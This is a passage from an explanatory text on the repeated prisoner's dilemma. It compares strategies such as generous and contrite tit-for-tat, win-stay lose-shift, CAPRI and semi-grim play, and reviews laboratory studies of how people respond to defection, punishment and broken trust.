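With q = 1/3 and 1% of moves going wrong, two generous players cooperate in 97% of rounds, against 50% for two tit-for-tat players. But a generous player also cooperates with a constant defector a third of the time, and averages 0.67 points a round to the defector's 2.33. Although both would score higher among cooperators, generous players do badly in a population full of defectors. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found that generous cooperation won in simulated evolution but could not establish itself alone. According to the magazine Discover, it needed harsher players to clear the way first, and these then disappeared.

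### Remembering who started it

A generous player forgives at random because the moves alone do not show whether a defection was a mistake. But the player who made the mistake often knows. Under contrite tit-for-tat, a player who has defected without provocation therefore accepts one retaliation without answering it. In the example, Ann retaliates in round 5 while Ben cooperates. Ben recognizes that his own defection provoked hers, so both cooperate in round 6. Recovery takes two rounds. A constant defector gains nothing after the opening round, because a contrite player who has done nothing wrong retaliates every time.

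Contrition also gives a selfish victim a reason to carry out tit-for-tat's threat. Without it, when δ is above 2/3, the victim would rather let a defection pass than start an alternation. If the offender is contrite, the victim earns 5 in the next round by retaliating, compared with 3 by letting the defection pass, and both players then return to earning 3 per round.

The repair fails, though, when a player misperceives the other's move. Suppose Ben cooperates in round 4 but Ann thinks he defected. Ann retaliates in round 5, believing she is justified. Ben sees her defection as unprovoked and retaliates in round 6. Ann thought the matter was settled, so she treats this as a new offense. The two then alternate defections, as tit-for-tat players do, each blaming the other. Generous players would still recover, since they can forgive without agreeing on who was to blame.

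A contrite player also needs a partner who accepts punishment in the same way. If Ben uses plain tit-for-tat and defects by mistake, Ann's justified retaliation sets off the usual alternating defections. This may explain a result in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995). Generous tit-for-tat did very well among players who had not adapted to noise, but when the others had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat was even better at restoring cooperation quickly.

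### Changing course after a bad result

Under win-stay, lose-shift, a player switches moves only after a low payoff (1 or 0), so the strategy doesn't require random choices or keeping track of who was at fault. When Ben defects by mistake in round 4, Ann gets 0 and switches to defection, while Ben gets 5 and keeps defecting. In round 5 both defect and get 1 each, so in round 6 both switch back to cooperation.

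The rule works because it responds to the player's own last move as well as the partner's. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* found that when deterministic rules respond only to the partner's last move, any error at all removes the advantage that repetition gives to cooperation. With deterministic memory-one rules, which respond to both players' last moves, the advantage survived when errors were rare.

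However, win-stay, lose-shift offers weak protection against a constant defector. Ann cooperates, gets 0 and switches to defection. She then gets 1, also a bad result, and switches back. She therefore cooperates every other round and averages 0.5. The defector alternates between 5 and 1 and averages 3, as much as a cooperator would. If the temptation payoff were slightly higher, the defector would do better than a cooperator. Even with these payoffs, a player gains from a single deliberate defection if the game might end, because the 5 comes first and the round of mutual defection that follows may never happen. *Generosity Pays in the Presence of Direct Reciprocity* (Martinez-Vaquero, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2012) found a similar pattern in simulated populations. Win-stay, lose-shift succeeded over a wide range of payoffs, but as the temptation to defect grew, many other rules succeeded too.

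The table compares the rules when both players move at the same time. The first column of figures shows the results when both players use the same rule and one defects by mistake.

| Rule | Rounds until both cooperate again | Constant defector's average | Player's average against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Needs another error | 1 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (q = 1/3) | 3 on average | 2.33 | 0.67 |
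| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |

Contrite tit-for-tat looks best in the table only because the table leaves out errors of perception and partners who use other rules. In wider competitions, the ranking depends on who takes part. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 45,600 tournaments with fields drawn from 195 programs and found no rule that did best everywhere. They advise retaliating readily when matches are short and being generous when there is noise. Where up to 10% of moves went wrong, the top program was DBS, with a median finish of first place. DBS models its partner's behavior and treats a single departure from that model as a probable accident. This takes far more computation than any rule in the table, but it directly addresses the uncertainty about whether a partner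 meant to defect.

### When the players take turns

When colleagues cover each other's shifts, one usually helps first, and the other has a chance to return the favor later. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) study this version of the game in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*. Ann and Ben take turns, and whoever moves can give up c so that the other gains b. The timing matters a great deal, because each player now responds to a move that was already a response to their own.

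The table shows what follows if Ben defects by mistake while both use the same rule. Ann moves next, then Ben, and so on.

| Rule used by both | Moves after Ben's mistake |
|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | D, D, D, D, D, D, … |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | D, D, C, D, D, C, … |
| Forgiver | D, D, C, C, C, C, … |

When players take turns moving, tit-for-tat has Ann answer Ben's defection with her own, Ben answer hers, and both keep defecting forever. This is worse than in the simultaneous game, where each player alternates between defecting and cooperating. Win-stay, lose-shift also fails to restore mutual cooperation. A player who has switched to defection returns to cooperation only after the partner defects again, and because the moves are staggered, the two never return at the same time and only every third move is cooperative.

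Forgiver is the rule that recovers from a mistaken defection. A player using it defects once after a defection, then offers cooperation again whatever the partner has done in the meantime. Ann retaliates and Ben answers her retaliation, but then Ann cooperates anyway, and so does Ben. Forgiver is not better than the other rules in general, however. When both players move at once, two Forgivers offer cooperation in different rounds and alternate as two tit-for-tat players do.

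Someone who always defects can exploit a Forgiver on every second turn. Whether this pays depends on how valuable help is. The defector receives b half the time, or b/2 per round, while two Forgivers who make no mistakes get b − c per round. Defecting is therefore worse as long as b is more than twice c. Errors raise the requirement somewhat. Zagorsky and colleagues derive the condition

b/c > (2 + ε − ε²)/(1 − 2ε),

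where ε is the probability that a move goes wrong. At a 5% error rate, help has to be worth about 2.3 times its cost.

They then simulated a population in which 26 simple rules competed and successful ones spread, with a 5% error rate and 100 rounds per game. When b was three times c, 77% of the random starting mixtures ended in a cooperative population that was 83% Forgiver. Another 18% ended with everyone using grim trigger, and 5% with everyone defecting. When b was only twice c, 33% ended in cooperation and 52% in grim trigger. So forgiveness spreads when there is enough to gain from restoring cooperation, and otherwise harsher rules tend to replace it.

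### Rules that cooperate fully and never lose

Each repair so far has at least one weakness. Murase and Baek describe the underlying conflict by defining two kinds of strategy, partner and rival. A player with a partner strategy earns the full payoff for mutual cooperation, here 3, when the other player uses the same strategy. If the other player's defections push this player's payoff below 3, the other player's payoff must also end up below 3. Neither player can then gain by departing from cooperation, so two players using the same partner strategy are in equilibrium. A rival strategy guarantees that the player's long-run average payoff is never lower than the other player's, whatever the other does.

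Without errors, tit-for-tat and grim trigger each qualify as both a partner strategy and a rival strategy. With errors, they remain rival strategies but stop being partner strategies, because two players using either rule no longer earn close to 3. Generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3 is a partner strategy but not a rival strategy, because a constant defector outscores it. Meeting both definitions is difficult because a player has to forgive accidental defections and punish deliberate ones without being able to tell them apart.

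Murase and Baek call a strategy that does both a "friendly rival". No memory-one strategy qualifies. A deterministic one would have to defect after being exploited and after mutual defection to avoid losing to a constant defector. It would also have to cooperate after mutual cooperation to cooperate with a copy of itself. The only choice left is what to do after defecting against a cooperator. Cooperating gives tit-for-tat and defecting gives grim trigger, and neither recovers from a mistake.

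Solutions appear with two rounds of memory, where Murase and Baek count eight friendly rivals among the 65,536 deterministic strategies. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) argues for the best known of these, which combines tit-for-tat with its opposite. A player normally uses tit-for-tat, but after breaking mutual cooperation by mistake, briefly does the opposite of what the partner last did. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* traces the recovery. After Ben defects by mistake, both players defect in the next round. Then Ben cooperates while Ann defects, and after that both cooperate. Over the three rounds starting with the mistake, Ann gets 0, 1 and 5 and Ben gets 5, 1 and 0, so they resume cooperation with equal totals.

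A third round of memory allows a faster recovery. Murase and Baek used a supercomputer to search all 1.8 × 10¹⁹ deterministic strategies of this length and found about seven trillion friendly rivals, roughly one in 2.6 million. They single out one, CAPRI, because people can state it in words. A CAPRI player keeps cooperating while both players cooperate. After breaking cooperation by mistake, a CAPRI player accepts one punishment. If the other player breaks it, the CAPRI player punishes once and then cooperates. If both have been defecting and either one cooperates, the CAPRI player takes the chance to restore cooperation. In every other case, the CAPRI player defects. Two CAPRI players recover from a mistake in two rounds, as contrite players do.

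Remembering a third round lets a player tell a punishment from an unprovoked defection. Suppose Ben defects on purpose, accepts Ann's punishment, and then immediately defects again. If Ann remembers only two rounds, she sees that she defected while Ben cooperated, and then Ben defected while she cooperated. She would see the same thing if she had defected by mistake and Ben had punished her, and in that case she should accept the punishment and cooperate. Ben could therefore defect twice for every punishment. If Ann also remembers the round before those, she can see that Ben defected first.

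Contrite tit-for-tat also seems to meet both definitions, provided that the errors are in the moves. It does so by keeping a running record of who is in the wrong. Remembering a fixed number of past rounds is not enough, because after a long stretch of mutual defection the recent moves no longer show who started it.

The guarantees hold only for long games with rare errors. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* notes that two players who end up in mutual defection may have to wait for another error to get out. At an error rate of 1%, this takes on the order of a hundred rounds. Friendly rivals also do not always take over when they are available. Murase and Baek (2023), in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, simulated strategies with memories of up to three rounds. Friendly rivals played only a minor role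 when everyone could meet everyone, because an ordinary partner or rival strategy was often good enough. When the population consisted of separate groups, friendly rivals became dominant and cooperation came close to its maximum, even where the benefit of cooperation was too low to sustain it in a single mixed population.

### When one partner's defection affects another

All of these rules assume that players keep each relationship separate. In practice, if Charlie lets Ben down in the morning, Ben may refuse to help Ann in the afternoon, although Ann has done nothing. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018) call this crosstalk in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*. It can be deliberate, when people pass on the treatment they have received, or accidental, when they confuse one partner's past actions with another's. To Ann, it looks like any other unprovoked defection.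 If Ben has confused her with Charlie, contrition will not help, because he does not know that he is in the wrong.

Reiter and colleagues modeled players who each play a separate repeated game with every neighbor in a network. Before each move, there is a probability γ that the player responds to the previous partner's last move instead of the current partner's. They placed one constant defector in the middle of a five-by-five grid of tit-for-tat players, with γ = 0.5. Defection spread from neighbor to neighbor until nobody cooperated. The same eventually happened in any network with any γ above zero. Tit-for-tat players only pass on the moves they receive, so nobody adds cooperation, while the defector keeps adding defections.

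When the other 24 players used generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3, the damage stayed near the defector because each act of forgiveness ended one chain of misdirected retaliation. But generosity has limits that depend on the network. Consider 16 players, where help gives the recipient three times what the helper gives up. In a circle with two neighbors each, the generous players earned more on average than the defector for γ up to 0.85. When everyone played with everyone, the limit was 0.41. The limit is higher in a circle because the previous partner is often also the current one, and then the confusion does no harm.

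Without crosstalk, plain tit-for-tat gives conditional cooperators the largest advantage over a defector. As crosstalk (γ) increases, the best level of forgiveness (q) rises at first, because forgiveness stops defection from spreading. Beyond a certain point, players can no longer contain the spread, and the best q falls because more forgiveness mainly rewards the defector. In simulations where players imitated successful neighbors at γ = 0.5, generous strategies evolved in the circle and the grid but not in the group where everyone played with everyone.

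## People in the laboratory: how a first defection is answered

The generous players in those simulations forgave at a preset rate, but people have to decide for themselves how to treat a refusal that may have been a mistake. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber added noise to a repeated prisoner's dilemma and had 384 subjects play it for money at Harvard in 2009 and 2010.

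Cooperating took 2 points from the player and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the group. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8, so it lasted eight rounds on average, and then everyone moved on to a new partner. In the four main groups, a computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Two more groups played with the 8-point benefit, one with an error rate of 1/16 and the other with no errors. Subjects knew these probabilities. They also learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but they saw only the partner's final move, not the intended one.

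The table covers the last four games each subject played. The fourth column measures leniency, which is how often subjects cooperated right after the first defection in a game that had been cooperative until then. The last column measures forgiveness, which is how often subjects who had been exploited and were now defecting went back to cooperating in the next round.

| Benefit ÷ cost | Error rate | Cooperation in all rounds | Cooperated after partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation |
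|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 32% | Under 30% | 15% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | None | 78% | 42% | 19% |

In the first row, constant defection is the only equilibrium. In the other noisy games, where cooperation can be an equilibrium, subjects let a first defection pass 63–77% of the time. In the games without errors, including two earlier experiments that Fudenberg and colleagues reanalyzed, they did so 13–42% of the time. People were much slower to retaliate when a defection could have been an accident, and many said so in a questionnaire afterwards.

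A short calculation shows why waiting for a second defection is sensible. Suppose 23% of partners always try to defect, as estimated for the fourth row, and the rest try to cooperate. With an error rate of 1/8, a constant defector is seven times as likely as a cooperator to defect on any given move, and a cooperator is seven times as likely to cooperate. If the partner cooperates once and then defects, the two observations cancel out, and the chance of facing a constant defector is 23% again. A second defection in a row raises it to 68%.

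### Lenient rules and what they earned

Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated which rules the subjects were using. From 20 candidates, some suggested by the subjects' descriptions, they estimated the mixture of rules that made the observed choices most likely. They used simulations to calculate each rule's expected earnings against that mixture. The table shows some of the results at an error rate of 1/8.

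| Rule | Share, benefit 1.5 times cost | Points per game | Share, benefit 4 times cost | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 29% | 3.73 | 23% | 21.04 |
| Grim trigger | 14% | 3.02 | 4% | 23.99 |
| Tit-for-tat | 19% | 2.40 | 7% | 29.01 |
| Tit-for-two-tats: defect after two defections in a row | 5% | 1.53 | 20% | 29.67 |
| Two-tits-for-two-tats: the same, but defect twice | 0% | 1.86 | 12% | 29.62 |
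| Lenient grim: defect forever after three rounds in a row with a defection | 6% | 1.79 | 11% | 29.23 |

When help was worth little, constant defection was the most common and most profitable rule. When help was worth four times its cost, the lenient rules earned the most, and plain grim trigger did badly because a single accident ended cooperation for good. Nobody seemed to use win-stay, lose-shift, even though it is an equilibrium at this benefit.

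A partner can exploit leniency. Against tit-for-two-tats, a player who alternates defection and cooperation never defects twice in a row, and so never provokes a response. Without errors, this player would alternate between earning 8 and 6 points, while a steady cooperator would earn 6 in every round. Almost nobody in the experiment did this. Other exploitative rules, which open with a defection and then cooperate leniently, would have earned slightly more than any rule the participants used, but at the highest benefit the gain was only 0.2%.

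Errors can make a lenient threat more credible. Consider a version of grim trigger that defects permanently only after two consecutive rounds with a defection. In a game without errors, a player can defect once without being punished, so the rule isn't an equilibrium. With errors, an accidental defection in the next round would trigger permanent defection, and this risk can outweigh the gain from defecting once. Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that at the highest benefit, the rule is an equilibrium for error rates between about 3% and 28%.

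The constant defectors are harder to explain, since at the highest benefit they earned 29% less than players of tit-for-two-tats. They may never have learned that cooperating paid more. At that benefit level, 16% of subjects defected in more than 85% of their rounds, so they had little chance to see how partners would respond to sustained cooperation. Kindness does not seem to explain why the other subjects were lenient. At the end of the session, subjects could give money to a stranger, and those who gave more were no more likely to have let a first defection pass.

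The results also depend on the list of candidate rules. *It's Payback Time*, by Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, reanalyzed the same data with one more rule, Payback, which resembles tit-for-tat but can be sustained in equilibrium. Most of the support for tit-for-tat shifted to Payback.

### Do people copy their partner at all?

Under tit-for-tat, a player defects after being exploited and cooperates after exploiting a cooperator. Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, checked this in four experiments with 748 subjects, using only games without errors. On average, subjects cooperated about equally often in the two situations, a pattern Breitmoser calls semi-grim. The difference between the two rates was statistically clear in only one of the 18 treatments (combinations of payoffs and δ).

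Teresa Backhaus and Breitmoser later tested the pattern on more data in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022). They reanalyzed almost 145,000 decisions by more than 1,900 subjects in 12 experiments, which again had no errors. The European Economic Review published the study in 2026. The table gives the probability of cooperating after each outcome, with the player's own move first.

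| | After CC | After CD (exploited) | After DC (exploiting) | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Semi-grim, rounded | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Subjects, first half of session | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Subjects, second half of session | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

With experience, subjects came to cooperate five percentage points more often after exploiting the other player than after being exploited (the two middle columns). If everyone used tit-for-tat, the gap would be in the same direction but 100 points wide. The gap varied across experiments. In the second half of one, subjects cooperated 39% of the time after exploiting and 13% after being exploited.

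The partner's move still matters a great deal, so "no reciprocity" is a strong description of this pattern. Among experienced subjects who had just cooperated, 97% cooperated again if the partner had also cooperated, but only 33% did if the partner had defected. The player's own last move, which tit-for-tat ignores, matters about as much. Semi-grim players respond to how many of the two players cooperated in the last round, not which one. Backhaus and Breitmoser suggest that people expect mutual cooperation or mutual defection to continue, but are unsure what will follow a round in which only one player cooperated.

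If two people play this way, a first defection disrupts cooperation for a long time. With the rounded probabilities, a one-sided defection leads to mutual cooperation in the next round only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and to mutual defection 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). Mutual defection tends to persist because each player then cooperates with a probability of only 0.1. In a game with no end, the pair would need about 31 rounds on average to return to mutual cooperation, compared with three for two players using generous tit-for-tat.

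These results are compatible with those of Fudenberg and colleagues because the conditions differ. A cooperation rate of about 0.3 after being exploited is within the 13–42% range they report for games without errors. In their games with errors, people let a first defection pass about twice as often. They also took account of what the partner had done two rounds earlier, which a semi-grim player ignores. Fudenberg and colleagues tested whether random forgiveness, as in generous tit-for-tat, could explain this leniency, and found that most of it came from people looking further back.

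### Three types of player

Average behavior doesn't show what any one person does, so Backhaus and Breitmoser also looked for types of player and found three. Defectors almost always defect. Strong cooperators open with cooperation more than 90% of the time in most treatments, and cautious cooperators do so 20–50% of the time. After the first round, both kinds of cooperator behave in the same semi-grim way.

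The next table shows the rule that best fits each subject's choices, first when only rules without randomization are allowed and then when the two semi-grim types are added.

| Best-fitting rule | Deterministic rules only | With semi-grim added |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 32% | 21% |
| Grim trigger | 22% | 5% |
| Tit-for-tat | 21% | 8% |
| Other deterministic rules | 25% | 5% |
| Semi-grim, cautious or strong | – | 61% |

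Most subjects who appeared to play grim trigger or tit-for-tat fit semi-grim better, even though its probabilities were rounded figures from the earlier work rather than estimates from these subjects.

Backhaus and Breitmoser then gave the deterministic rules a large advantage. For each of the 32 treatments, they chose the best of 27 models built mainly from such rules, and some of these models let subjects switch rules between games. This amounts to picking the best of about 10⁴⁶ combinations across all treatments. A single model with constant defectors and two types of player who could randomize still fit better.

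### The case for tit-for-tat and grim trigger

Dal Bó and Fréchette read much the same evidence differently. In their survey, constant defection, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together account for at least 70% of the estimated strategies in 11 of 17 treatments. In reply to Breitmoser, they point out that five deterministic strategies exactly match 84% of subjects' play in games of more than one round, once subjects have some experience. These are the three strategies above, constant cooperation, and a version of tit-for-tat that opens with defection.

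Asking people for their rules gives more direct evidence. Dal Bó and Fréchette, in *Strategy choice in the infinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, had subjects design strategies to play in their place. Many chose tit-for-tat or grim trigger, and specifying a strategy hardly changed how they behaved. When δ was 0.75 and the temptation to defect was small, 35% chose grim trigger, 30% tit-for-tat and 12% constant defection. When δ was 0.9 and the temptation was large, 17% chose grim trigger, 39% tit-for-tat and 14% constant defection.

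### Why the same choices fit both accounts

A strategy specifies what a player would do after every possible history, but each game produces only one history. If two players always cooperate, researchers can't see how either would have answered a defection. Researchers distinguish strategies by what players do in the rounds after a one-sided defection, and most subjects face few of those rounds.

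The 84% figure is less decisive than it looks because in a two-round game, either second move after a one-sided defection matches one of the five rules, whichever player defected. For example, if a player cooperates first and the partner defects, cooperating next matches constant cooperation, while defecting matches tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Someone who tossed a coin after every one-sided defection would therefore get a perfect score in these games. Games of more than two rounds are a stricter test, but the share falls only to 79%.

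Average cooperation rates are also ambiguous. If exploited players cooperate a third of the time on average, each of them might cooperate a third of the time, or a third might always cooperate and the rest never. Breitmoser adds that random choices can make players seem to remember more rounds than they do. A semi-grim player who happens to cooperate after the first defection and defect after the second looks like someone using tit-for-two-tats.

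The estimation methods cannot fully settle the matter, because they assign every subject to some rule on the researcher's list. Dal Bó and Fréchette acknowledge that if a popular rule is missing, its share is attributed to a similar one. This problem affects both sides. When Backhaus and Breitmoser simulated populations of players who used deterministic rules from their list, their method misclassified these populations as semi-grim in fewer than 2% of runs. But when other researchers simulated players whose rules were not on the list, some of these players were classified as semi-grim.

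To tell the accounts apart, researchers need to observe the same person in the same situation many times. A tit-for-tat player would almost always defect after being exploited and almost always cooperate after exploiting a partner, while a semi-grim player would sometimes cooperate and sometimes defect in both situations. Backhaus and Breitmoser made a rough version of this comparison using experienced subjects who had faced a given situation at least five times. After being exploited, only 141 of 448 subjects departed clearly from an even split between cooperating and defecting. Most of the others therefore showed no sign of a fixed response, although with only five observations a single slip can hide one. After exploiting a partner, 235 of 431 subjects departed clearly from an even split, which fits the semi-grim account less well.

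People may not play the way they plan to. Backhaus and Breitmoser discuss an experiment in which subjects first played in the ordinary way and later specified a probability of cooperating after each outcome, for use in 20 games at once. In ordinary play, they cooperated 35% of the time after being exploited and 45% of the time after exploiting the other player. In their plans, the figures were 17% and 46%, which is closer to tit-for-tat. Backhaus and Breitmoser think that committing to one plan for many games changes the incentives, because it spreads the risk. Alternatively, people may approve of tit-for-tat as a policy but apply it inconsistently when someone has just let them down.

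A third approach removes uncertainty about the partner. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) told subjects that they were playing against a computer using grim trigger. The best reply then followed from the payoffs and δ, yet only 1–3% of subjects always acted as rational choice theory predicts. Uncertainty about partners therefore cannot be the only source of irregular play. But the result doesn't show that people randomize, since a subject who followed a fixed but mistaken rule would also have departed from the prediction.

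On present evidence, semi-grim better describes what people do after a one-sided defection when there are no errors. The evidence that individuals randomize, rather than follow rules nobody has listed, is weaker.

### When the first cooperative move is worth the risk

The dispute is about what happens after the first round. There is more agreement about the opening move, which depends heavily on how costly it would be to meet a defector. In the earlier example, where the partner was equally likely to use grim trigger or to defect always, this risk raised the required δ from 0.5 to 0.6. The general formula comes from comparing two plans. A player who uses grim trigger expects

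½ × R/(1 − δ) + ½ × [S + δP/(1 − δ)],

and one who always defects expects

½ × [T + δP/(1 − δ)] + ½ × P/(1 − δ).

The first is at least as large as the second when (R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − S, which gives

δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S) = (5 − 3 + 1 − 0)/(5 − 0) = 0.6.

The equilibrium threshold, (T − R)/(T − P), does not include S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector. If S fell from 0 to −5, the equilibrium threshold would stay at 0.5, while the second threshold would rise from 0.6 to 0.8. Matthias Blonski, Peter Ockenfels and Giancarlo Spagnolo derived the second threshold from general conditions, one of which is that cooperation should disappear as S becomes very low.

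Behavior follows the second threshold more closely. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's pooled data, subjects playing their fifteenth game opened with cooperation 20% of the time when δ was below this threshold and 63% of the time when it was above. Where δ was high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium but still below the second threshold, they cooperated about as often as people who meet only once. Exceeding both thresholds does not guarantee cooperation, however. Two treatments with δ = 7/8 did so, but the loss from cooperating with a defector was far larger in one of them. By the seventh game, 86% of subjects opened with cooperation where the loss was small, compared with about a third where it was large.

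Noise seems to weaken the relationship. Fudenberg and colleagues applied the same test to tit-for-tat in their noisy games, and cooperation passed it only when the benefit was at least 2.5 times the cost. Yet first-round cooperation was already 75% at a ratio of 2 and only slightly higher, 79%, at 2.5.

The threshold also has a connection with semi-grim play. Breitmoser proved that semi-grim strategies can form an equilibrium of a particularly robust kind only when δ is above it. With the usual payoffs and δ = 0.75, one semi-grim equilibrium has cooperation probabilities of 0.90, 0.37, 0.37 and 0.10, which is close to what subjects do. A player facing such a partner is always indifferent between cooperating and defecting:

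- If the partner cooperates this round, defecting gains 2 points now but lowers the chance of the partner's cooperation next round from 0.90 to 0.37. That cooperation is worth 5 points, of which 4 come at once to a player who defects and 1 comes later, because a partner who has just cooperated is more likely to do so again. The expected loss is 0.75 × 0.53 × 5, or 2 points.
- If the partner defects, defecting gains 1 point and lowers the chance from 0.37 to 0.10. The expected loss is 0.75 × 0.27 × 5, or 1 point.

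At a lower δ, future payoffs count for less, so the drops in probability have to be larger to balance the same gains. At δ = 0.6 the drops add up to exactly 1, and at any lower δ they would have to add up to more than 1, which is impossible.

The later study gives reasons to doubt that people play this equilibrium. Backhaus and Breitmoser found semi-grim behavior even where δ was too low for the equilibrium to exist. When the payoffs or δ changed, the cooperators' behavior after the first round changed little, but the shares of the three types did change. As δ rose toward the threshold, the share of defectors fell and the share of cooperators rose. Above the threshold, strong cooperators came to outnumber cautious ones. Backhaus and Breitmoser suggest that people may bring habits from familiar interactions into the laboratory and adapt them slowly.

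Opening moves also depend on earlier partners. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's data, subjects were 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their last partner had done so. Fudenberg and colleagues found a smaller effect in their noisiest games, where 72% of subjects opened with cooperation if their last partner had, and 65% if their last partner had opened with defection. A first defection can therefore also reduce cooperation with the next partner, who had no part in it. This resembles crosstalk, but subjects may be reasonably learning how many people cooperate.

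### Withholding help or paying to do harm

All these subjects could respond to a defection only by defecting or letting it pass. Dreber, Rand and colleagues added a third option in *Winners don't punish*. Their 104 subjects played games in which another round followed with probability 0.75. Cooperating cost a player 1 unit and gave the partner 2 units in one version and 3 in the other. Defecting gained the player 1 unit and cost the partner 1. In some sessions, players could instead pay 1 unit to make the partner lose 4. Both defecting and punishing withhold help, but punishing leaves the player 2 units worse off than defecting does, and the partner 3 units worse off.

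| Partner's benefit from help | Cooperation without punishment | Cooperation with punishment | Share of moves that were punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 52% | 7.6% |
| 3 | 43% | 60% | 5.8% |

The option to punish raised cooperation considerably but did not significantly change average earnings in either version. The gains from extra cooperation roughly equaled the losses from punishment.

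The players who punished most also tended to earn least. With the lower benefit, none of the five highest earners ever punished. To check whether the punishers had simply met worse partners, Dreber and colleagues compared how subjects responded just after a partner defected. Subjects who were more likely to punish the defection earned less, while the high earners usually defected in return. This makes bad luck with partners a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out that punishers played differently in other ways.

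In one game, a player cooperated, met a defection and then punished four times in a row, while the partner defected throughout. The player who punished finished with −10 and the partner with −9. If the first player had defected instead of punishing, and the partner had still defected every time, their totals would have been −2 and 3. In another game, two players exchanged defections early on and were cooperating again by the fourth round.

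Dreber and colleagues report that punishment typically failed to restore cooperation and sometimes led to a series of punishments in return. In Bayer's six-round games, by contrast, punishing restored cooperation more often than defecting did. Being able to punish did not raise people's earnings in either experiment. Both used short games, however, and Dreber and colleagues allow that punishment might raise earnings in longer ones, where a pair has more rounds to benefit from restored cooperation.

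## After a betrayal: timing, apology and compensation

Players in those experiments could respond to a defection, but defectors could not apologize or pay anything back. Psychologists who study broken trust also examine when a refusal does the most damage and what the person who refused can do about it afterwards.

### A bad start and a later lapse

An early defection might do a lot of harm, because people use their first dealings with someone to judge that person's motives. *Beyond Reciprocity* (Rumble, Willcox and colleagues, 2022), a review of research on pairs, favors this view and describes these early interactions as diagnostic. The other possibility is that an early defection might do little harm, because there is not yet much trust to break.

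In *Getting Off on the Wrong Foot*, Lount, Zhong and colleagues (2008) tested the two ideas against each other. In their first experiment, 138 students at an American university read a short text on the benefits of cooperation, then played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a computer program they believed was another student. The program defected in rounds 1 and 2, in rounds 6 and 7, in rounds 11 and 12, or never. It defected twice because people often excuse a single defection as an accident, as the experiments with noise showed. After the breach it cooperated for 30 rounds, whatever the student did. When ten rounds remained, the students learned that the game would end soon. A second experiment used the same design with 108 students, who also reported their feelings and their impression of the partner.

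| Partner defected in | Cooperation in last ten rounds, first experiment | Cooperation in last ten rounds, second experiment | Anger just after the breach (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 69% | 61% | 4.8 |
| Rounds 6 and 7 | 77% | 82% | 4.0 |
| Rounds 11 and 12 | 92% | 86% | 4.0 |
| Never | 88% | 83% | 1.6 |

In the first experiment, later cooperation differed by three quarters of a standard deviation between the groups with the earliest and the latest breach, which is fairly large for a study of this kind. The partner's overall record is unlikely to explain the difference. When the students learned that ten rounds remained, the program had cooperated in 20 of 22 rounds (91%) with the first group and in 30 of 32 (94%) with the third. The students' opinion of the partner right after the breach did predict later cooperation, and it was lowest when the breach came earliest.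 Anger faded over the next 20 rounds and did not account for the difference.

Among students who met a defection at the start, individual cooperation rates varied almost as widely as they could, given the average, so most of these students probably cooperated nearly all the time while a minority nearly always defected. The program never retaliated, so defecting earned more than cooperating in every round. Some of the minority may have continued to distrust their partner. Others may have defected in response to the breach, noticed that the program didn't retaliate, and kept defecting because it earned more. With a human partner, who might also have stopped cooperating, the early breach could have done more or less damage.

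Lount and colleagues also argue that any breach leaves a lasting "seed of distrust". They base this on the last round, when a player can rely only on trust. In the first experiment, 62% of the students whose partner had never defected cooperated in that round, compared with 53% after an immediate breach and 49% after a late one. Neither difference was statistically significant by itself. Pooling both experiments gave a p-value of 0.04, but only on a one-sided test. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.08, so the evidence for this claim is weak.

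The main result may not generalize to other people and settings. The students were Americans who had just read about the benefits of cooperating, so a defection in round 1 probably surprised them. Where people expect little from strangers, an early defection might matter less. The analysis also left out 34 students who had defected in the first round or around the time of the breach, so it covers the more cooperative players. Ten cooperative rounds are also a poor model of a year of working with a colleague.

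It is also unclear whether early or late breaches do more harm once cooperation has begun. In the first experiment a breach in rounds 11 and 12 did less harm than one in rounds 6 and 7, but in the second there was little difference. By contrast, Bottom, Gibson and colleagues (2002), in *When Talk Is Not Cheap*, had found that a breach after fifteen rounds drew more emotion and reduced cooperation more than one after five. They did not test a breach in the opening round, so their result does not contradict the finding that a bad start is especially hard to repair.

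### How retaliation can grow

In a prisoner's dilemma, retaliation can last longer but can't become harsher, because defection is the harshest move available. In most disputes, though, people choose how strongly to respond, so a small slight can become a serious quarrel if each response is a little stronger than the last.

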